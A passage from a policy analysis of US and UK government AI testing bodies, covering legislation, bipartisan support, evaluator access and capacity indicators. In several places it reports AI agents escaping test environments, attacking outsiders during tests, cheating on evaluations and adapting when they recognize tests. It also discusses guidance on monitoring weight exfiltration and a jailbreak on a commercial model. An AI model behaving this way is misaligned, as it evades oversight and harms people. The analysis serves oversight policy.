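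Money is another likely cause. The UK institute has about eight times the center's budget, so it can afford to pursue a question that may take years and produce nothing a minister can use. An agency that has to publish something useful several times a year, as the center does, will naturally prefer scoring models' hacking ability to studying whether they deceive their operators.

Some of the most important British findings on misalignment also came out of security work. Both the cheating and the July attacks on strangers came to light in hacking tests, because somebody noticed them and had the time and mandate to investigate. When Britain narrowed its mission in 2025, it dropped its work on bias but kept its work on loss of control.

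### Did the incidents of 2026 widen the American agenda?

Before the summer, even people who wanted more oversight mostly asked for more work on misuse. In May, ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) called the reported focus on cybersecurity "warranted and timely" and proposed adding at least chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks.

NIST had already begun to widen its focus slightly. On 14 May, following a directive in the AI Action Plan, it held a workshop for more than 400 people on managing AI incidents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the resulting report covers harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Official interest in unintended actions therefore predates the July escapes and can't be entirely a reaction to them.

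The escapes did change what legislators wrote about. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in August, House Democrats told Anthropic the "deeply troubling cybersecurity incidents" might have serious implications for national security, and that they wanted hearings. Senator Gillibrand's office released a letter that used OpenAI's escape to argue that case-by-case regulation couldn't handle "cybersecurity and other risks". In the letter to Lutnick, Khanna quoted a researcher who had found Kimi K3 "very good at following a goal by any means necessary".

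On 13 October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House about "tens of thousands of incidents" that companies and researchers were examining. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they wanted the center to speed up standards for "safety and security" and to have enough money and expertise to test models for "serious national security risks". The senators brought back the word "safety" but still described the purpose of testing in terms of national security.

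Three days later, the center, the NSA and CISA published their guidance on incidents, the center's clearest work on misalignment since the renaming. The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and that break the operator's limits or weaken human oversight. They distinguish this, where the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or information is the target. An agent can therefore cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorized payment, a case the House Democrats' phrase wouldn't have covered.

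The guidance contains ten voluntary practices. It says companies should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often, watch the channels an agent could use to copy its own weights, be able to stop an agent quickly, and tell the government and the public about incidents. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls the guidance the government's most detailed on securing the environments where companies test models. The agencies warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, had told Congress earlier that month that leading companies did almost exactly that.

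All this is mainly advice on containing agents and responding to incidents, and it doesn't measure how often a particular model tries to escape, or why. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer, while the ability to detect loss of control lagged. The government's pre-release review has a similar gap, since its benchmark covers only hacking ability.

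The American agenda has therefore widened in guidance but, as far as the public can tell, not yet in testing. The next step would require few new resources, because the center already has software for finding cheating in its test logs and records of more than 40 evaluations. It could search those records for agents that exceeded their instructions and publish how often each model did this, including the American ones.

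## Was there a bipartisan core that kept the work alive?

There probably was a bipartisan core, but it was narrow. Since 2024, Republicans and Democrats in Congress have agreed that a federal body should test advanced AI for national security dangers, and the US center mostly kept the work covered by that agreement and lost the work outside it. The agreement has not yet produced a law, much money or protection from the White House. In Britain, the institute survived a change of ruling party so easily that party politics explains little about it.

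### What the explanation predicts

The hypothesis is that testing for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons had supporters in both parties, so a new government had little reason to end it. Work associated with one party lost its protection when that party lost power.

If a bipartisan core kept the work alive, the surviving activities should be those both parties had defended before the change, and the cuts should fall on the rest. When the center is under threat, some of its defenders should come from the president's own party. Votes on the center should be lopsided even when the same legislators split over other AI questions.

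The cuts mostly fit the idea that bipartisan support kept work alive. The Trump administration kept the tests for hacking and weapons, and it dropped fairness from the skills it wanted from the center's outside partners. But it also dropped tools for authenticating and labeling synthetic content, even though both parties wanted them, possibly because it linked the subject to misinformation. In February 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which would give the center this task. In June, the House Science Committee voted 35–0 for a separate bill on tracing the origin of digital content.

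### Votes in Congress

Bipartisan support for the center's work predates its renaming. On 11 September 2024, while Joe Biden was president, the House Science Committee approved a bill to create a similar body, as Hendrix (2024) reported in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The bill, which never became law, was sponsored by the Republican and Democratic heads of the House's AI task force, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu. Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, stressed that none of the nine bills it passed imposed burdensome requirements.

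Obernolte tried again under Trump. On 25 June 2026 the committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the center into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The coalition had survived the change of president, but the bill's statement of purpose no longer mentioned safety. The 2024 bill referred to leadership in evaluating "the robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, and the 2026 bill, in otherwise almost identical wording, refers only to evaluating AI systems.

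As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would assign the center most of the work it already does: voluntary agreements with developers, tests for hacking and weapons risks, and comparisons of American systems with those of adversaries. It would also fix some of the center's weaknesses. The director would get a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The center could hire up to 15 experts at pay above the normal federal limits.

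The committee's Republican majority also accepted, by voice vote, three Democratic amendments on the center. They cover standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and tracking how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. These subjects relate to the risk of losing control of AI, so the parties may agree on more than the risks from hackers and weapons. The sponsor of a Democratic proposal to add child safety assessments withdrew it before a vote.

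Past bipartisan support didn't protect every proposal at the same meeting. In 2024 the committee had approved, by voice vote, a bill to expand AI research among groups underrepresented in science. In 2026 it rejected an amendment to write into law ExpandAI, a National Science Foundation program with a similar aim. This seems to fit the hypothesis, since Republicans had turned against diversity programs in the meantime. But the committee also rejected an amendment to allow up to eight AI centers at community and technical colleges, an idea it had approved in 2024, so members may have objected to the spending instead.

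Several other bills would affect the center.

| Bill | Main effect | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Puts the center into law to develop voluntary best practices | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee, 26 February 2026 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Puts the center into law with $300 million over three years; regulates developers; overrides some state laws | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 |
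| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Puts the center into law with $20 million a year | Approved by committee, 25 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Requires audits and incident reports from developers | Introduced 23 July 2026 |

By early December there was no sign that any of these bills had become law. AIP's tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, lists nothing after the June vote. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, as Obernolte's first bill did.

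A unanimous committee vote is therefore weak evidence that a law will follow. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release has come through the annual defense bill, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). Congress must pass that bill every year, so legislators attach other measures to it. The version enacted in December 2025 had a title on AI and other emerging technologies, but two months later senators were still proposing to give the center its first statute.

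### Who defended the center, and why

The center's supporters in Congress gave different reasons for backing it. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin presented the bill as a way to protect critical infrastructure and carry out Trump's AI Action Plan. He also warned about Chinese investment. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, Lofgren (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, called the center "a bipartisan initiative to measure risks of advanced AI systems".

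Five days after the vote, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His letter is good evidence for a bipartisan core because he was criticizing a decision by a president of his own party. He didn't challenge the National Security Agency's new role, and he asked for publication only "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American companies and researchers compete, and that the center's DeepSeek report had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

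The letter that Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds sent on 13 October was more ambitious. Besides money and expertise for the center, they asked for independent testing by the Energy Department and its national laboratories, supplemented by qualified private testers. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, they addressed the letter to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs a White House task force on super intelligence.

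Support that rests on several different reasons can last, since no single setback removes them all. But it is unclear what happens when those reasons conflict. A report that a leading American model had dangerous flaws would serve Lofgren's purpose of measuring risk, while someone who values the center for helping American companies compete might want the report kept private.

### Continuity in Britain

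Britain's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and lost power to Labour in July 2024. Labour kept the institute and its chair, Ian Hogarth, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It then added the criminal misuse team and the Alignment Project. By October 2026 Labour had changed prime ministers, and ministers were lobbying Washington to protect the institute's access to American models.

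This fits the prediction that testing for security dangers would survive a change of party, but the cuts don't. The Conservatives had put bias and discrimination on the institute's list, and Labour, the party more associated with equality law, ruled out a focus on them, so partisan hostility can't explain the change. A simpler explanation is that Labour wanted to concentrate a limited staff on severe risks, and perhaps also to stay close to the new administration in Washington.

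The British institute also kept doing alignment research, which has no obvious supporters among voters of either party. The research may have survived because few politicians cared enough about it to object.

### Other explanations

Four other explanations could account for the US center's survival, and they don't exclude one another.

| Explanation | Fits well | Fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties supported testing | Committee votes under two presidents; Budd's letter | Little money; no statute |
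| Developers wanted one federal contact | Testing agreements that outlasted the 2025 renaming | Companies also accepted a review led by other agencies |
| Officials wanted evidence on China | Reports on Chinese models that continued after June 2026 | Tests of American models; guidance on measuring uplift |
| Agencies tend to persist | The same methods and many of the same tasks before and after the 2025 renaming | A proposed increase for the center while the rest of NIST faced cuts |
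| Models became dangerous hackers in 2026 | New testing agreements and the executive order that year | The center's survival through 2025 |

Developers had practical reasons to want the center. It offered them free expert testing, and Lutnick had made it industry's main point of contact in government for this work. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding. A company would also rather explain its model once, to specialists, than separately to each concerned department. But a company risks little by supporting a body that can't regulate it, so industry support may have followed the center's survival more than caused it.

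The China explanation best fits the center's reports on individual models, since all those published after the 2025 renaming covered Chinese models. Congress keeps adding work of this kind. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes an October proposal for NIST to help American companies stop foreign rivals from copying their models' abilities by training on their outputs. But rivalry with China doesn't explain why the center spent much of 2025 attacking OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to find flaws, which it reported privately.

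The timing suggests that AI models' hacking ability alone did not save the center. By the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the center had already survived the firings, tested DeepSeek's models and helped to repair ChatGPT Agent, and the four senators had introduced their bill. The jump in hacking ability probably explains why the White House took up testing so energetically that spring, but not why the center still existed to do it.

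Inertia is harder to rule out as an explanation for the institute's survival in 2025, when closing it would have required a decision and renaming it let ministers claim a change with little effort. It is a weaker explanation for the 2027 budget, in which the President requested more money for the center and less for nearly everything around it. If the center had merely been overlooked, its budget would have been cut too.

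The Commerce Department's records from February to June 2025 would be the most useful evidence. They might show whether anyone proposed closing the institute, who objected, and whether the objections mentioned Congress, companies or China. No public evidence shows that a member of Congress intervened during those months, so the bipartisan explanation relies on votes and letters that mostly came later.

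Future events could also help show which explanation is right. If Chinese developers stopped releasing strong models and officials lost interest in the center, that would favor the China explanation. If companies kept giving their engineers' time to the center even though the White House now decides on releases, that would suggest they value the testing and not just the political contact. If the administration blocked a critical report on an American model, it would matter whether Republicans such as Budd protested as they did in June.

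Even then, the explanations would overlap. Members of Congress cite China and hacking among their reasons for supporting the center, so bipartisan support may partly be how those worries turned into votes.

### The price of unanimous support

The committee's bill authorizes $20 million a year, less than the $27 million the President had already requested for 2027. The committee chose this low figure even though authorizing money doesn't commit Congress to spend it.

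Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called the sum in it "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, ten times the center's funding at the time. Roll Call reported that he withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet tell exactly how much the center needed. Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, thought even $100 million might be too low, but worried that the wrong number could hurt the bill's chances later. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on specially paid experts. Both Republicans wanted more money but put off asking for it, presumably because they expected resistance from outside the committee.

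The larger Obernolte–Trahan draft, which Roll Call described in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), includes the higher sum, which Cybersecurity Dive put at $300 million over three years. But the draft ties the center's future to the much more divisive question of whether federal law should override state laws on AI development. Democrats criticized that part, while some Republicans objected that the rules for developers could hold back innovation. The hypothesis predicts this for a contested subject, but it also means the most generous funding proposal is in the bill least likely to pass unanimously.

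Because the center had no statute behind it, the Commerce Department could rename it twice and change its director at will, and the White House could reportedly halt its publications with an instruction that has not been made public. Members of Congress could only write letters. The committee's bill would not fully solve this. It says the director "may" publish evaluations but does not require it, and the Commerce Secretary would still appoint the director. The bill would also forbid publishing information from a developer without its consent.

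Support in both parties gives little protection against disputes within the party in power. Most of the center's troubles since the 2025 renaming came from disputes among Republicans, including those over Collin Burns's appointment and the June 2026 order. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that in September the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, told Axios that guardrails for the most advanced models "make sense to me", while Trump saw no role for Congress.

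### What the parties have not agreed on

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that somebody should test powerful models, but proposals differ on who. Obernolte's committee bill would use the center, while Trump's order gives the leading role to the Treasury and the security agencies. Cantwell wants government and private testers to divide the work by expertise. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has spoken of "independent judges".

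They also differ on what the tests should cover. The executive order's benchmark measures only hacking, while the House bill also names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In October, Cantwell proposed that NIST write standards for loss of control and for agents that escape from test environments. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes this as a change from her position in February, when she co-sponsored the Senate bill on voluntary standards. Her new plan would require developers to submit to continuous testing, and those that broke the rules could face civil or criminal penalties.

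The deepest disagreement is over whether testing should bind developers. The House committee's bill gives the center no regulatory or enforcement power, and bars governments from regulating a developer using information it gives the center. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would fine large developers up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety requirements. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill, took up the draft's audit and transparency provisions seven weeks later. Senate negotiators went further and discussed letting the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

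The summer's incidents made such ideas more popular but did not settle the debate over them. On 15 September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the wider negotiations had stalled and that senators might not even introduce a bill before the November election.

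## How can one tell whether safety capacity survived?

Safety capacity is what a government needs to find out whether an AI system is dangerous and to act on the answer. Since January 2025, Britain's institute has widened the range of dangers it tests for and gained deeper access to some models, but public evidence doesn't show how its staff, computing or budget changed. The US center gained access to more companies' models but lost some of its freedom to report on them, so whether its safety capacity survived depends on how much weight one gives to that freedom.

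### What to look at

The table's ten indicators cover what a testing body has (inputs), what it does (activities) and what changes as a result (effects). A body's capacity has survived if it can do about as much as before.

| Indicator | Where to find evidence | Loss | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: technical staff | Budget requests, staff pages | Nobody left who can run a particular test | Specialists in a new field |
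| Input: money | Appropriations, department accounts | Funding rises more slowly than testing costs | Funding rises faster |
| Input: computing | Contracts, published costs per run | Limits stop tests before models finish | Longer or more numerous runs |
| Input: legal footing | Statutes, executive orders | Officials can more easily end the work | A legal right to test |
| Activity: models tested before release | System cards, institutes' reports | More major models go untested | A larger share of major models |
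| Activity: depth and length of access | System cards, company surveys | Only the final version, for a few days | Early versions and full reasoning, for weeks |
| Activity: range of dangers | Research agendas, published tests | Tests stop while the danger remains | Tests for new dangers |
| Effect: faults repaired | Company and institute posts | Companies leave reported flaws open | Testers confirm more repairs |
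| Effect: releases changed | Release dates, company statements | Companies ignore serious findings | Findings delay or limit a release |
| Effect: findings outsiders can check | Reports, methods, data | Only officials see the results | Other teams can repeat the tests |

Much of this evidence comes from the companies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) as well as launch candidates. That is useful evidence of depth, but the answer doesn't include how many days the testers had. Evaluators can fill such gaps. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that they disclose enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it.

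### How a single indicator can mislead

The number of evaluations is a poor measure of their depth. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a web page by the nonprofit METR, lists nine model evaluation reports from 2025 and only two from 2026, the later one from September. But in early 2026 METR also assessed the risks of AI agents inside four companies. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The US center's count of more than 40 evaluations likewise doesn't show whether its evaluations became deeper or shallower.

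Counting repairs can also mislead. In April 2026 the UK institute found a universal attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not verify the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported. This repair would count as a success unless the count included only repairs confirmed by the original testers. That stricter count would also show a step back from 2025, when the institute repeatedly attacked OpenAI's improved safeguards.

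Secrecy can make an active body look idle. Without OpenAI's and NIST's later accounts, for example, an outsider might have scored the center's work on ChatGPT Agent as zero. The right entry for secret work is "unknown". Congress could replace many of the unknowns by requiring an annual count of models tested, days of access and serious findings, without technical details.

A lack of delayed releases is also hard to interpret. Companies may be ignoring the testers, or the testers may be finding problems early enough for engineers to fix them before launch. Evidence on whether companies fixed the problems testers found helps distinguish the two.

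### Capacity compared with the task

Comparing an institute before and after its renaming shows what it lost or gained, but not whether it can still do its job, because AI models have also changed.

Suppose a body can thoroughly test four models a year. If companies release eight major models one year and 16 the next, the share it can test falls from half to a quarter, even though it has lost no staff or money.

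Faster progress has a similar effect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. If testing costs rise in proportion to the pace of progress, a fixed budget of $10 million now buys as much testing per unit of progress as $5 million did before, or between $3.3 million and $7.7 million across METR's range. The proportional rise is a guess, because automated tests cost little to repeat but new ones can take months to build.

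The same access may also reveal less than it used to. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests limited to a model's inputs and outputs are becoming less reliable for behavior such as deception, because models increasingly recognize tests and adapt. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing final versions could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A body that has kept all its 2024 capacity to test finished models may therefore still miss some of the most serious dangers.

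### Access inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices, which sets a stricter standard for judging government access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six-person team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company can't veto METR's reports, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

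This was an improvement on METR's earlier terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company had the right to block publication. It did not block the review or redact any of it.

Deeper access came with heavier redaction when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on missing evidence. Readers therefore know roughly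 what they can't check, but they know less than that about the US government's tests of American models.

OpenAI's program is narrower. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four embedded assessors (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
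- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce, a nonprofit lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

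OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes the program in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

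Even this limited access includes things that the public terms of the US center's agreements don't promise, such as training data and records of how models behave inside the company. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That is about seven times the center's annual budget, though the commitments may cover several years.

A government tester can also use classified facilities and secret knowledge about weapons, and it can warn officials who have the power to restrict a model. It may protect sensitive material better too. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But government control does not guarantee safe testing, since agents attacked strangers during the UK institute's tests in July.

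In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't hold Anthropic to account because it has too few people and close social ties to the industry, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The objection about authority is right, but it also applies to both government institutes, since companies can stop cooperating with them.

### Standards for the evaluators

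Several proposals would make evaluators' independence easier to judge. The AEF-1 standard, described in METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If the government institutes published a similar statement with every test, outsiders would know how long the institute had the model and whether the developer could edit the findings.

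The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, fund them from fees paid by participating companies, and assign them to audits. Developers could no longer choose their own auditors. The proposal favors private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be under government oversight, so the White House could pressure it to protect a company.

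Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, providing the first money. Assessors would then depend less on any one company, but no less on the industry as a whole. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, although it uses free computing from them. It lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its donors, so the private and government testers are not entirely separate.

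Draft European rules would go further by making access a legal power. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), the draft covers model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a company gives its own employees. Such a power would protect a tester's access if a company changed its mind, but the tester would still need staff who could interpret the results.

Accreditation also assumes that somebody knows what a competent assessment looks like. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young to support that assumption. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop standards from it. If Cotra is right, official accreditation of secret assessments could create confidence that the methods don't yet justify.

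### The indicators applied

Each column below describes the public evidence on one body at that date, including work from the preceding year. "Unknown" means the evidence is inconclusive.

| Indicator | US, Jan 2025 | US, Dec 2025 | US, Dec 2026 | UK, Jan 2025 | UK, Dec 2025 | UK, Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
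| Annual money | No separate line | About $10m | About $10m | Unknown | Unknown | About £60m |
| Computing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Legal right to test | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| Companies giving early access | 2 | 2 | 5 | At least 2 | At least 2 | At least 1 confirmed |
| Depth of access | Pre-release models | Workings of safeguards | Safeguards often reduced; length unknown | Pre-release models | Workings of safeguards, for months | Safeguards off; full reasoning in one case |
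| Dangers in published tests | Hacking, biology, AI development | Hacking, hijacking, jailbreaks | Adds biology and chemistry | Hacking, biology, AI development | Adds chemistry, self-copying, persuasion | Adds sabotage and attacks on outsiders |
| Faults repaired | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, with retesting | One reported repair, unconfirmed |
| Releases delayed by findings | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |
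| Published results on American models | Joint reports | Mostly comparisons | Mostly comparisons | Joint reports | Yes | Yes |

The British institute has grown most clearly in the range of dangers it tests for. Its access became deeper but less secure. Its budget before 2026 is unknown, so the table can't show whether more money paid for the growth.

The American record is more mixed. The number of companies rose from two to five, but reports devoted to American models stopped, and the best evidence of repairs dates from 2025. The main uncertainties about the US center are now how deep its tests go and what they achieve.

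Both bodies count as unchanged on legal rights and delayed releases because they started with neither. Measured against the task, these are still weaknesses, because in two years of rapid progress neither body gained the legal right to see a model, and neither is publicly known to have delayed a release.

### If independence matters more than access

A simple score shows how the verdict can change. Give a body +1 for growth since January 2025, 0 for survival and −1 for loss. The US center gets +1 for access, because more companies now share models with it, and −1 for independence, because White House officials reportedly paused its publications. If independence has a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, and access has the remaining weight, the center's total is

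(1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × (−1) = 1 − 2*w*

The total is positive when *w* is below one half and negative when it is above. An official who only needs private warnings about dangerous models could reasonably call this growth, while a member of the public who has to rely on published findings could reasonably call it a loss.

Britain's score depends on how one treats the White House's request to withhold models in September. If it counts as a setback in access, it offsets the gain in depth, and the institute scores 0 on both access and independence, however the two are weighted. This reading seems fairer, since the institute went on publishing awkward findings about American companies. But someone who thinks a tester can't be independent while a foreign government can interrupt its work would give Britain +1 for access and −1 for independence, the same scores as the US center.
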